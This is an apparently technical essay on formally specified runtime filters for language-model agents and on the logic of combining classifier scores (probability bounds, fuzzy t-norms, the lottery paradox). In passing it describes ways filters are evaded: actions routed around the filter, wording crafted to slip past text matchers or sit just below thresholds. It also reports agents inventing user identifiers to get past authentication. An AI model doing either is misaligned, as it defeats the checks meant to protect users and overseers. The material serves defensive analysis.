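A proof that a filter follows its rules takes several things for granted:

- The environment model is right. If the robot's brakes are worn and sometimes fail to lower its speed, a shield computed for good brakes may let it get too close to the wall. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, any behaviour that the model rules out counts as a win for the shield, so the proof promises nothing after it occurs. The filter can at least detect the mismatch and raise an alarm.
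- The labeller is right. This is a strong assumption for "contains personal data", but even a simple fact such as a robot's distance from the wall comes from a sensor that can be wrong.
- Every relevant action goes through the filter. If the assistant can also run programs on a computer where the bank's password is stored, it can pay someone without calling the payment tool, and the running total will be wrong.
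- The code runs the rules correctly. These proofs concern mathematical automata, while the deployed filter is a program that may contain bugs. Ray tested an implementation of the two simplifications by comparing it with the full calculation, but only for caps of up to three and traces of up to five events, and describes this as "not a mechanized proof". The solver, the compiler and the database that stores the totals can have bugs too.

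## How well do formally specified filters work around language models?

Five systems published in 2025 and 2026 place explicit true-or-false rules around language models. AgentSpec, Agent-C and AgentLTL control which tools an agent calls, so ordinary code can determine most of the facts their rules check. TRAC and SpecGuard can also enforce rules about what a model writes, so their labellers have to interpret language. Each system's developers ran their own tests, mostly on different tasks, so a higher percentage does not always mean a better filter.

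### Rules about tool calls

Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec uses trigger-condition-action rules with four possible responses: stop the agent, prompt the user to inspect the action, run a predefined action, or have a language model re-examine the plan. Re-examination gives up much of the benefit of an explicit rule, because the rule only triggers the review, and the outcome depends on a fallible model.

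Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. It intercepted over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code, on a test set covering 25 types of vulnerability. It also eliminated all hazardous actions, such as those that could start a fire, by agents controlling household robots in ten categories of task. Self-driving vehicles using it obeyed the law in every tested scenario. Checking a rule took milliseconds.

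These results depend heavily on who writes the rules. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write them instead, the rules for household robots missed 29% of the hazards, and about 4% of their alarms were false. The model's rules also caught 87% of the risky code but kept vehicles within the law in only five of eight scenarios. AgentSpec executes a rule the same way whoever wrote it, so the missed hazards were ones the rules did not cover.

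Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, whose rules, unlike AgentSpec's, can refer directly to earlier tool calls and to stored data. One of their examples comes from a shop whose agent must confirm who a customer is before doing anything else. Before the agent can look up an order, the Agent-C rule requires three things:

- An earlier call found the customer's account by email address.
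- That account owns the order.
- The order exists.

Agent-C translates such rules into first-order logic. While the language model is writing a tool call, a solver checks whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model try again, up to a retry limit, and penalises the wording it just rejected. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, Agent-C can redo a single argument or function name. Commercial providers do not reveal the probability of every possible next token, so with their models Agent-C has to redo the whole call.

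Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, a standard set of customer-service tasks. Conformance measures how often the agent kept to the policy on using tools, and task success counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking it:

| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Task success alone | Task success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
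| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

A filter can help an agent finish its work. A run that breaks the policy scores zero on this measure anyway, so blocking a violation cannot lower the score, and the agent may complete the task on a retry. But even when every tool call conformed to the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about a quarter of its tasks.

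The same study compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard, a language-model judge that reads written policies. Open-weight models conformed 38% of the time on average without a filter, 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. In one case, a customer asked to return a camera, and the agent under DynaGuard looked up the order and disclosed its details before confirming the customer's identity.

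AgentSpec's 82% is well below the results its developers reported. Kamath and colleagues say AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the data that tools store, such as who owns an order. They were also testing a competitor to their own system, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better rules.

AgentLTL, a first-order temporal language for agents, lets a developer use one specification to score completed traces, block proposed calls that would violate it, or train the model with the score as a reward. On a benchmark of procedures with ordered, branching and repeated steps, blocking forbidden calls and warning the model improved compliance for five of seven models.

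Two models did not improve, even though a filter can stop every forbidden call. A likely reason is that many procedures also require actions, such as checking the inventory, and a filter cannot force the agent to take them.

Training can help with such missing steps. It raised accuracy by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5 on types of procedure that the model had not seen in training. Some of these tasks gave the tools unfamiliar names, so the model had probably learned something about procedures and not just memorised the order of particular tools. This result is more encouraging than those of Könighofer and colleagues, in whose experiments training behind a shield mostly produced less safe controllers. But the model may learn to exploit a mistake in the specification, and a score computed from that specification would not reveal it.

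### Rules about conversations

For rules that depend on what people and models say, one alternative to a formal filter is to give a strong language model the whole record and ask whether anyone broke a rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with their own system, TRAC, in which a language model only labels events as they occur, for instance as "payment confirmed". A program then applies the LTL rules by progression, rewriting each formula after every event. TRAC matched or exceeded frontier models that judged alone, even when its labellers were small models.

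The language model has a different task in each method. Suppose the rule is that the company must eventually pay every valid invoice. The payment may come in the next message or months later. A judge has to find the invoice and its payment in the record and connect them, while TRAC's labeller only has to recognise each one when it appears. In controlled experiments, the judges' accuracy fell markedly as the events in a pattern moved further apart, and also as the number of rules or propositions grew. The distance between events is not a problem for progression, because the formula keeps the unpaid invoice on record however many events come in between.

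However, a labelling mistake in TRAC can have lasting effects. If the labeller misses that the user has revoked access, the formula stays as it was, and TRAC allows every later email. A judge that rereads the conversation each time could still detect the revocation later. TRAC's advantage is probably smallest for rules about a single message, because they don't depend on earlier messages. Newer judges may also handle long records better.

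TRAC can intervene before a violation happens. It samples possible continuations of the interaction, estimates the risk of a violation, and changes the agent's input or replaces its output if the risk is high. This significantly reduced violations by agents while largely preserving their performance on tasks. Because TRAC estimates risk from samples, it isn't guaranteed to predict every violation.

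SpecGuard, published in October 2026, uses text matchers instead of a learned labeller. Li and colleagues designed it for conversations in which harm becomes apparent only over several turns. Fifty-two matchers look for features such as particular phrases, numbered steps and quantities, and six more connect a request to earlier ones. SpecGuard derives 15 propositions from these matches: six about the user's message, seven about the reply and two about the history of the conversation.

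Ten specifications describe forbidden combinations of these propositions. Four concern a single turn, such as:

◇( harmful objective ∧ request for instructions ∧ substantive reply ∧ procedural detail ∧ ¬refusal )

The other six concern two consecutive turns. One of them matches when a user states a harmful objective, then asks the model to continue in the next turn and gets detailed help. Every specification requires evidence from a reply, so a harmful request that the model simply refuses never triggers an alarm. SpecGuard holds back each reply until it has checked all ten specifications. If one matches, SpecGuard reports the specification, the turns and the words that triggered it, whereas most classifiers give only a label or a score.

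Li and colleagues do not allow any proposition that already contains the verdict, such as "the reply is unsafe". With that proposition, a developer could write the whole specification as ◇unsafe, and the automaton would only repeat a classifier's label. Separate propositions let readers see from the rule why the filter blocked a reply. For example, a model might answer a harmful request with a refusal, general safety information or detailed instructions, and the specification shows that only the instructions count as a violation.

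The developers excluded 11 verdict-like labels and confirmed that adding them to 5,000 random traces never changed a result. Some of the remaining labels still resemble verdicts. Deciding whether an objective is harmful is a judgment about safety, and one of the intermediate labels that can establish "procedural detail" is called "harmful action details delivered", which sounds much like the excluded label "harmful delivery". But no proposition can trigger an alarm alone. Developers are also limited in how far they can remove judgment from the propositions, because propositions that recorded only individual words would change with every paraphrase.

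The tests used 10,075 recorded conversations from three sets and compared SpecGuard with four open-weight classifiers. The table shows SpecGuard and whichever classifier had the best overall score on each set, with whole conversations as the unit:

| Test set | SpecGuard miss rate | SpecGuard false-block rate | Best classifier's miss rate | Best classifier's false-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
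| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 1.6% | 2.8% | 37.3% | 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3.1% | 10.7% | 51.2% | 0.9% |
| SafeMTData | 9.3% | 3.6% | 41.7% | 6.5% |

The miss rate on SafeMTData means something different from the other two. That set counts a whole attack as a violation even if the model refuses in its final reply, so a miss does not always mean that harmful content got through.

The comparison favours SpecGuard because it could use the conversation history, while the classifiers judged each exchange separately. But most of SpecGuard's lead came from its matchers and single-turn rules. With only its four single-turn specifications, it scored 0.899 on the English SafeDialBench, where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. The best classifier scored 0.652. Adding the six temporal specifications, which cover consecutive turns, raised SpecGuard's score to 0.942.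 They caught 172 more violations and raised 14 more false alarms.

The text matchers do impressively well, but they were tested on conversations fixed in advance, so no attacker could adapt to the filter. Someone who studied the matchers could look for wording they miss, which is how people evade lists of banned phrases. The miss rate against a determined attacker may therefore be much higher than the rate in the table. Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the specifications could help attackers.

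A false-block rate of 10.7% would also be very high for a public chatbot, and it is far above the increase in refusals that Anthropic's constitutional classifiers caused. But a safety benchmark probably contains more borderline conversations than ordinary traffic does, so SpecGuard might block a smaller share of harmless conversations in practice.

### What happens to the task after a block

A filter that correctly blocks an action may still leave the agent unable to finish its task. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), the filter intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation.

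One reason is that a single missed violation makes a whole run unsafe. If an agent attempts ten violations and the filter has an independent 94% chance of stopping each, at least one gets through in 46% of runs. The agents also rarely recovered from a block. The recovery rate was 21% for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on simpler procedural tasks, and close to zero on complex retail tasks. When agents completed a task unsafely, it was mostly because they had invented a user identifier to get past authentication. The "tax" in the title refers to the longer conversations and extra computation that the filter caused.

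Agent-C seems to contradict this result, since it raised success rates on tasks from the same benchmark. The choice of models may partly explain the difference. According to Dantas and colleagues, the verifier-tax study used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which are much weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. But Agent-C also raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B, another open-weight model, from 25.5% to 53.3% on retail tasks.

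The filter's response to a violation probably matters too. Agent-C gets the model to write a different call, and its rules can check an identifier against the shop's records, so an invented one fails. However, AgentSpec also raised Qwen3-32B's success rate, to 37.4%, while DynaGuard lowered it to 9.6%. Filters differ a lot in how much they disrupt the agent, and finding out why would require testing them all with the same models.

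Dantas and colleagues suggest that a refusal puts an agent in a situation that was rare in its training, where its mistakes compound. They note that none of the studies they reviewed has tested this hypothesis. They recommend checking whole plans, verifying identifiers against trusted records, and finding a safe alternative whenever the filter blocks something.

The same review calls runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but says its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. The figures it cites for preventing unsafe behaviour come from different methods, and go from 65.37% for ProbGuard, in one study of household agents, to 100% for AgentSpec, in household and driving tests. ProbGuard learns how agents tend to behave and warns when a violation becomes likely. Agents under ProbGuard still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

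Little is known about how much these filters slow agents down. Of six enforcement systems the review compared, only AgentSpec came with a measured time per check, and no study reported how filtering affected task completion time. SpecGuard, which appeared after the review's search, averages 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary CPU. For a simple run-time monitor, the time per action does not grow with the length of the run. Checking a whole plan in advance is much harder, and the reviewed systems that do it have handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions.

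### Conformance to the formula and to the policy

The systems differ in where their facts come from, which affects the kinds of errors that remain:

| System | Source of facts | Test | Likely source of remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | code written for each setting | unsafe code, household hazards, driving | missing rules |
| Agent-C | tool calls and stored data | retail and airline tasks | tasks that the agent fails to complete |
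| AgentLTL | tool calls | multi-step procedures | required steps that the agent skips |
| TRAC | a language model | rules about events far apart in time | wrong labels |
| SpecGuard | text matchers | recorded conversations | wrong labels and missing rules |

Agent-C's 100% conformance means that its agents never broke the formulas, given the facts in the trace and the shop's records. Agent-C rejects any call that would break a formula, so a lower figure, measured against the same formulas, would have indicated a bug. Conformance can be 100% even if a formula is wrong or a record is misleading.

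Kamath and colleagues print two of their formulas, and neither quite matches the English policy. The policy lets the agent identify a customer by email address or by name and postcode, but one of the formulas accepts only the email lookup. A filter that applied this formula would block customers who gave a name and postcode, yet conformance would stay at 100%. The version they tested may have covered both cases.

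The other formula concerns refunds, which must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. It accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The refund tool may check this itself. If it doesn't, the agent could send a refund to a stranger's gift card, and the trace would still satisfy the formula.

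Even a formula that matches the policy can rely on a fact that does not establish what the company needs to know. The shop's agent counts a customer as identified once it finds an account by email address. The lookup may be correct and the order may belong to that account, but the person typing could be anyone who knows the customer's email address. The agent would then disclose the order to the wrong person while fully following the rule. Dantas and colleagues give the claim of 100% conformance in restricted settings their lowest certainty rating because it rests on only two studies, of Agent-C and AgentSpec, in narrow areas.

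SpecGuard's automata are proven to raise an alarm exactly when the propositions match a forbidden pattern, but the proof does not guarantee that the matchers get the propositions right. In the English SafeDialBench test, SpecGuard raised an alarm on about 175 of 1,634 conversations that the benchmark counts as harmless. If the benchmark's labels are right, each of those alarms came either from a proposition that the matchers got wrong or from a specification that forbids too much.

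## Why are true and false not enough when a classifier supplies the facts?

SpecGuard's matchers return true or false for each proposition, but a learned classifier usually returns a score between 0 and 1. A truth table has no row for 0.6, so the developer has to convert the score before the rule layer can use it. Developers usually do this by setting a threshold. Scores above it count as true, the rest count as false, and the rule layer applies classical logic to the results.

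For example, Google's developer page *SafetySetting* defines a setting for the Gemini models' filters as a category of harm and a threshold. By default, the filter blocks content if its probability of harm exceeds the threshold. Google's *Safety settings* lists four levels of probability: negligible, low, medium and high. A developer who chooses "Block most" lets through only content whose probability of harm is negligible.

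Applying a threshold to the classifier's score works well when a rule depends on only one uncertain fact. In the assistant's privacy rule, only "the message contains personal data" needs a classifier. If the recipient is not approved, the probability that the email breaks the rule equals the probability that it contains personal data, so a threshold on one is also a threshold on the other. Problems arise when a rule combines several scores.

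### How thresholds go wrong

Suppose a hospital's filter must block any outgoing message that both describes a medical condition and identifies a patient. Either is acceptable alone, as in a health leaflet that describes conditions or an appointment reminder that identifies a patient. For one message, the classifiers give both propositions a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, both count as true, so the filter blocks the message.

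If the scores are accurate probabilities, then out of 100 messages with these same two scores, 60 describe a condition and 60 identify a patient. If these are the same 60 messages, all 60 break the rule. But the 40 messages that describe no condition could all identify a patient, which would leave only 20 that do both and break the rule. The two scores therefore show only that the probability of a violation is between 0.2 and 0.6. If it is 0.2, the filter wrongly blocks 80 of the 100 messages.

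Thresholds can also let through something that is almost certainly forbidden. Suppose a filter must block any reply that falls into at least one of ten categories of harm, and a reply scores 0.4 in each. All ten propositions count as false, so the filter allows the reply. If the categories are independent, meaning that belonging to some doesn't change the probability of belonging to the others, the reply falls into none of them with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so the probability that it should have been blocked is about 0.994.

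Real categories are unlikely to be independent, because a threatening message is more likely than most to be hateful too. If all ten always occurred together, the probability of a violation would be only 0.4. To tell these cases apart, the filter would need information about how the categories are related, which a list of ten "false" values doesn't contain. Lowering the threshold reduces the problem but does not remove it. With a threshold of 0.05 and ten independent scores of 0.04, the filter would allow a reply that has about a 0.34 probability of breaking the rule.

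In both examples, the filter makes the mistake of rounding the scores before it combines them. In *Fuzzy Logic and Probability*, Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) distinguish "A is probable and B is probable" from "A and B is probable". The hospital's filter establishes the first statement but acts as if it had established the second.

### Degrees of belief and degrees of truth

So far the scores have been degrees of belief, meaning the probability that a true-or-false statement is true. A number between 0 and 1 can also be a degree of truth, meaning how far a graded statement holds. Hájek and colleagues describe probability as a theory of degrees of belief and fuzzy logic, a family of logics with truth values between 0 and 1, as a theory of degrees of truth.

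An example of a degree of belief is a filter's score for the statement "the attached scan shows a valid card number" when the scan is blurred. If the last digit could be a 3 or an 8, and only one of them would make the number valid, the filter might reasonably give the statement 0.5. The number is either valid or not, so a sharper scan would move the score to 0 or 1.

A score can express a degree of truth. If a reply lists the steps but leaves out the quantities, the score for "the reply gives detailed instructions" could reasonably be 0.5, because the reply is moderately detailed. The score doesn't reflect missing information, since the filter has the full text of the reply.

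In a comment printed with Elkan's *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994), De Silva and Attikiouzel show what happens when somebody confuses uncertainty with partial truth. John Doe's aeroplane has crashed and nobody knows whether he survived. One respondent says it is half-true that Doe is alive and half-true that he is dead. Fuzzy logic usually gives an "and" statement the lowest degree of truth among its parts, so this respondent must also say it is half-true that Doe is both alive and dead. The other respondent doesn't know whether Doe is alive, but knows that he can't be both.

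De Silva and Attikiouzel intended this as an objection to fuzzy logic, but it seems to apply only to using fuzzy logic for ignorance. In another comment on Elkan's article, Dubois, Prade and Smets argue that partial truth is not uncertainty. Their example is a man whose height we know to be exactly 1.75 metres. He may still be neither completely tall nor completely not tall, so "he is tall and not tall" is a fairly natural description, although "he is alive and dead" never is.

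### What a classifier's score could mean

A classifier's score could be a degree of belief or a degree of truth, depending on how the developers trained it. Many classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled "yes" or "no", and their scores estimate the probability that a person would answer "yes". If careful people would all agree about a message, the score is a degree of belief about what the message contains. But when people disagree because the case is borderline, a score of 0.6 might be a confident prediction that six in ten would say "yes", which is closer to a degree of truth. The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies.

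Thresholds are still unsafe if we read scores as shares of people. Suppose five people judge the hospital's message. Three say it describes a condition and three say it identifies a patient, but only one says both. A majority accepts each proposition, although four of the five think the message complies with the rule. Voting theorists call this the doctrinal paradox.

A classifier can also learn from graded ratings, such as how severe a piece of content is. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that give each category of harm two scores, one for the probability that the content is harmful and one for its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a developer might consider "The robot slashed me up" more severe. Of the two scores, severity is closer to a degree of truth for the statement "this content is severe". A filter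 that used only the probability score would treat content that is probably an insult as worse than content that might be a death threat.

Both kinds of doubt can be present at once. A filter that scores a half-written reply, as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers do, has to work without the rest of the text, and even the finished reply may be only moderately detailed. Lawry, of the University of Bristol, models such cases by assigning probabilities to descriptions of the world in which each statement is true, false or borderline. The filter could then assign a probability of 0.3 to the reply being a borderline case of "detailed", which is different from predicting that the reply will be detailed to degree 0.3.

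### Why a truth table cannot combine probabilities

Unlike the classical connectives, probabilities are not truth-functional. No table with an entry for every pair of numbers can give the probability of "A and B" from the probabilities of A and B.

The probability of an "and" statement can't be computed from the probabilities of its two halves alone. Let A be "the card number is valid", with probability 0.5. "A and A" means the same as A, so its probability is 0.5. "A and not A" is a contradiction, so its probability is 0. In each statement, both halves have probability 0.5, so a table for "and" would need two different entries for the same pair of probabilities. If B were an independent statement with probability 0.5, "A and B" would have probability 0.25, which would require a third entry. "Or" has the same problem, because "A or A" has probability 0.5 and "A or not A" has probability 1.

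"Not" is the exception, since the probability of "not A" is always 1 minus the probability of A. As Elkan notes, multiplying two probabilities gives the probability of "and" only when the statements are independent. In general, if A has probability a and B has probability b, all that follows is:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A ∧ B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A ∨ B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

The upper limit for "and" holds because A and B are each true whenever "A and B" is, so "A and B" can't be more probable than either. The lower limit comes from the identity P(A ∨ B) = a + b − P(A ∧ B), which subtracts the overlap to avoid counting it twice. P(A ∨ B) is at most 1, so P(A ∧ B) is at least a + b − 1. The limits for "or" follow from the same identity. With a = b = 0.6, the first line gives the hospital's range of 0.2 to 0.6.

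For a longer list of statements, the probability that at least one is true lies between the largest of their probabilities and their sum, capped at 1. For ten categories at 0.4, the range is 0.4 to 1. For ten categories at 0.001, it is 0.001 to 0.01, so treating them all as false does little harm. Rounding is dangerous mainly when scores are far from 0 and 1 or when a rule combines very many of them.

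A cautious filter could use the upper limit of the range. It would block the reply with ten scores of 0.4, because the probability of harm might be 1. At a threshold of 0.5, it would also block a reply with ten scores of 0.06, because the upper limit is 0.6, even though the probability could be as low as 0.06. Information about how the categories occur together would narrow the range and let the filter allow some of these replies.

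The limits also assume that all the probabilities rest on the same evidence. In Elkan's example, a melon is red inside with strength of evidence 0.5 and green outside with strength 0.8. He argues that the two observations reinforce each other, so the melon should count as a watermelon with a strength above 0.5. Dubois, Prade and Smets object that probabilities don't behave this way, because "red inside and green outside" can't be more probable than "red inside". Both positions make sense if somebody fixed the 0.5 before seeing the outside. A green rind makes red flesh more probable, so the 0.5 should go up, and the probability of the conjunction can go up with it.

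This could easily happen in a filter with two classifiers, one for the text of an email and one for its attachment. If the attachment is a named patient's scan, "she had the operation in March" is much more likely to identify somebody. The score from a classifier that reads only the text cannot reflect this, so the limits may exclude the right answer if the filter applies them to that score.

### "Unknown" is not a third truth value

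A simpler idea is to add a third value, "unknown", for scores in the middle. *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States* (Dubois, 2011) criticises the best-known version, Kleene's three-valued logic, which represents "unknown" as ½ and gives "A or B" the larger of the two values. If A is unknown, "not A" and "A or not A" are both ½.

Kleene's tables lose information that the filter has. Suppose one rule requires encryption for a message to a patient and another requires it for a message to anybody else. If it is unknown whether the recipient is a patient, the message still needs encryption. But Kleene's tables give "the recipient is a patient or is not" the value "unknown", so a filter that used them could not establish that one of the rules applied.

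Dubois argues that "unknown" describes what somebody knows about a statement. It means that both truth values remain possible, so it is a set of truth values rather than a third truth value. The right procedure is to consider each possibility and check whether the conclusion is true in all of them. Truth tables fail for the "open" verdict of a run-time monitor for the same reason.

### The collapse to 0 and 1

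For classical propositions, these problems can't be avoided by replacing probabilities with another measure of belief and combining its values with cleverer tables. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, show that if such a measure is compositional (truth-functional) for every connective, it can assign only 0 and 1, so it can't express any uncertainty.

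Elkan quotes a version of this result for any finite set of propositions closed under the classical connectives. This version covers all connectives that are continuous in a sense Dubois and Prade define. The reason is easy to see if we assume that raising the number for one half of an "and" or "or" statement never lowers the number for the whole. Let g be the measure of belief. Classical logic requires g to give equivalent statements the same number, contradictions 0, and statements that must be true 1. For any proposition A, let x = g(A) and y = g(¬A).

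1. "A and A" and "A or A" are both equivalent to A. The tables for "and" and "or" must therefore both give x for the pair (x, x).
2. "A and not A" is a contradiction, so the table for "and" must give 0 for the pair (x, y). "A or not A" must be true, so the table for "or" must give 1 for that pair.
3. Suppose x is no greater than y. Replacing the second x in (x, x) with y cannot lower the result for "and". That result goes from x to 0, so x must be 0.
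4. Suppose instead that x is at least as great as y. The same replacement cannot raise the result for "or". That result goes from x to 1, so x must be 1.

One of these cases always applies, so g(A) is 0 or 1 for every proposition A. Some assumption like the one about raising numbers is necessary, because if statements with different meanings always had different numbers, a table could in effect identify the statements from their numbers and list the right answer.

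A measure can avoid the collapse by being compositional for only some connectives. In possibility theory, "A or B" is as possible as the more possible of the two, but the possibility of "A and B" can't be calculated from the possibilities of A and B alone. If nothing is known about John Doe, "he is alive" and "he is dead" both have a possibility of 1, while "he is both" has a possibility of 0. This expresses ignorance well, but not how often something happens, which a company needs to know to estimate a filter's error rates. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* concludes that a fully compositional measure of belief is at best "a poorly expressive tool".

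The other way to avoid the collapse is to give up some of the classical laws used in the proof. Elkan had argued that fuzzy logic collapses too. His proof added a classical equivalence to the usual fuzzy rules and showed that any two statements must then have either the same degree or degrees that add up to 1. Dubois and Prade reply that nobody should expect this equivalence to hold in fuzzy logic. It depends on the law that "A or not A" is always fully true, and that law fails for graded statements. That seems right, so the collapse is a problem for degrees of belief but not for degrees of truth.

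### The lottery paradox

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how probable a statement must be before it is rational to believe it outright. The Lockean thesis, one natural answer, says that we should believe any statement whose probability is above some threshold close to 1. *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Igor Douven, explains that this conflicts with two other natural principles. The first is that if we may believe each of two statements, we may believe both together. The second is that we may not believe contradictions.

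Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 shows the conflict. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket loses with probability 0.999, so with a threshold of 0.99 we should believe that each ticket will lose. If we combine these beliefs, we should believe that all the tickets will lose, but we know that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction for any threshold below 1.

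A filter with thresholds can be in this position. Suppose the hospital knows that exactly one of 1,000 files on a shared drive contains a patient's record, but not which one. A classifier gives each file a score of 0.001, so the filter treats each one as free of personal data. The filter would then allow an assistant to email the whole drive to a stranger, although the email is certain to contain the record.

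The problem gets worse if the filter uses a solver and the hospital adds "one of these files contains a patient's record" to the facts. The facts then contradict each other, so no values satisfy them and the solver can't find a counterexample to any rule. Every email therefore counts as complying with every rule, even emails unrelated to the drive.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to stop joining beliefs together. Dubois mentions a logic of "risky knowledge" by Kyburg and Teng in which accepting A and accepting B does not entail accepting "A and B". But the hospital's rule is about messages that both describe a condition and identify a patient, so a filter that can't join those two facts can't apply the rule. A threshold of 1 also avoids the contradiction, but then the filter could accept only what is certain, and a classifier's judgments are almost never certain.

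### The case for keeping true and false

The uncertainty is in the filter, not in the facts. The card number in the blurred scan is valid or invalid whether or not anybody can read it, and one file on the drive definitely contains the record. A defender of bivalence can therefore accept everything above about probabilities and still hold that every proposition in the rules is true or false.

A company can give a vague phrase a sharp boundary. For example, it could define "detailed instructions" as instructions with at least three steps and one quantity. The boundary would be slightly arbitrary, and users could try to stay just below it, but staff and software could apply the same rule.

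The verdict must also be definite, because an assistant either sends an email or doesn't. Escalating to a person only postpones the decision. Every filter therefore needs a cut-off, which a developer can choose by the error rates it produces. Applying the cut-off to each fact before the rules have combined them is a mistake. If the filter first calculates that the reply with ten scores of 0.4 is harmful with probability 0.994 and then applies a cut-off of 0.5, it blocks the reply.

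Some evidence also suggests that crude scores can be good enough. In another of the comments on Elkan's article, Chandrasekaran recalls an experiment with Mycin, an early medical expert system that attached degrees of certainty to its rules. Cooper and Clancey made these degrees coarser, and Mycin solved the same cases as well as before. Chandrasekaran argues that Mycin's medical knowledge supported right answers and counted against wrong ones so strongly that moderate changes made no difference.

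A content filter will often be in the same position, because most messages are plainly harmless. But unlike Mycin's patients, some users want the system to get the wrong answer, so they have a reason to write messages that score just below every threshold, where rounding does the most damage.

### Two repairs

Classical logic is both bivalent and truth-functional, but a filter that keeps the scores has to either give up bivalence or stop treating the scores as truth-functional. These choices lead to quite different logics.

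Giving up bivalence suits graded statements. "The reply is detailed" may then be 0.5 true, and the filter computes the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts, as it would with a truth table. The calculation is fast and needs no information about how the facts are related. However, some classical laws fail, so "the reply is detailed and not detailed" can be half-true. Serchuk also rejects Elkan's argument in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, but points out that this doesn't establish that fuzzy logic is the right tool. Its supporters still have to explain why we should use it to model vagueness.

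Keeping bivalence suits facts that are definite but unknown. The filter considers every possible case, and within each case every proposition is true or false, so the ordinary truth tables apply. It then adds up the probabilities of the cases in which the rule blocks the message. Two ways of filling in the hospital's example show why the original scores are not enough:

| Describes a condition | Identifies a patient | Verdict | Probability with the most overlap | Probability with the least overlap |
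|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | block | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| true | false | allow | 0 | 0.4 |
| false | true | allow | 0 | 0.4 |
| false | false | allow | 0.4 | 0 |

Each proposition has probability 0.6 in both columns of numbers, but the probability of a violation is 0.6 in one column and 0.2 in the other. The filter therefore needs either a probability for each combination of facts or an assumption, such as independence, that determines those probabilities. If the propositions were independent, the probability of a violation would be 0.36. The number of combinations doubles with every new proposition, so ten propositions have 1,024 combinations. Languages such as ProbLog exist partly to organise this calculation.

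Logics that address this problem keep statements about the world separate from statements about belief. *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty* (2024) represents events with ordinary propositional formulas and applies operators to them to express an agent's degrees of belief. Dubois argues that any logic of uncertainty needs these two levels. With only one, a filter can't distinguish "I do not believe that this message identifies a patient" from "I believe that it does not". A filter that has not yet processed the message should accept only the first statement.

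The two repairs can also work together. Hájek and colleagues treat "A is probable" as a graded statement whose degree of truth equals the probability of A, even though A itself is true or false. If the card number is valid with probability 0.9, then "it is probable that the card number is valid" is 0.9 true. Their logic combines these graded statements truth-functionally, but it treats "A and B is probable" as a separate basic statement rather than computing it from "A is probable" and "B is probable". Its extra axioms express the laws of probability, and Hájek and colleagues prove that exactly the probability measures satisfy them. In *Reasoning about uncertainty of fuzzy events*, Flaminio, Godo and Marchioni survey extensions in which A can be graded too. A filter could use such a logic to express how probable it is that a half-written reply will be detailed.

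## What happens if truth comes in degrees?

Fuzzy logic computes the degree of truth of a compound statement from the degrees of its parts, which suits graded statements such as "the reply is detailed" or "the car is close". There are several ways to do the calculation, and each breaks at least one law of classical logic.

### Three ways to define "and"

Most systems give "not A" the degree 1 − a, where a is the degree of A. There is less agreement about "and". In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen set out the usual requirements. The order and grouping of the conditions must not matter, raising one condition must never lower the result, and adding a fully true condition must leave the result unchanged. A function that meets these requirements is a t-norm. The three best-known t-norms, with the version of "or" that goes with each, are:

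| Name | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) |

Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz logic all agree with the classical truth tables when every degree is 0 or 1, but they differ in between. Suppose a filter must block any reply that gives detailed instructions on a dangerous subject. For one reply, "the instructions are detailed" has degree 0.6 and "the subject is dangerous" has degree 0.7. The conjunction then has degree 0.6 in Gödel logic, 0.42 in product logic and 0.3 in Łukasiewicz logic. If the filter blocks at 0.5 or above, it blocks this reply only under Gödel logic.

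No t-norm gives more than 0.6 when it joins 0.6 and 0.7, because raising the 0.7 to 1 cannot lower the result, and 0.6 joined with 1 is 0.6. Gödel's "and" takes the minimum, which reaches this limit. It is therefore the strictest choice for a rule that blocks when its conditions hold, and the most lenient for a rule that permits.

The same three formulas gave the upper limit, the independent case and the lower limit for the probability of "A and B". The facts determine which value in that range is the right probability, but with degrees of truth the developer chooses the formula, and that choice is part of what the rule means.

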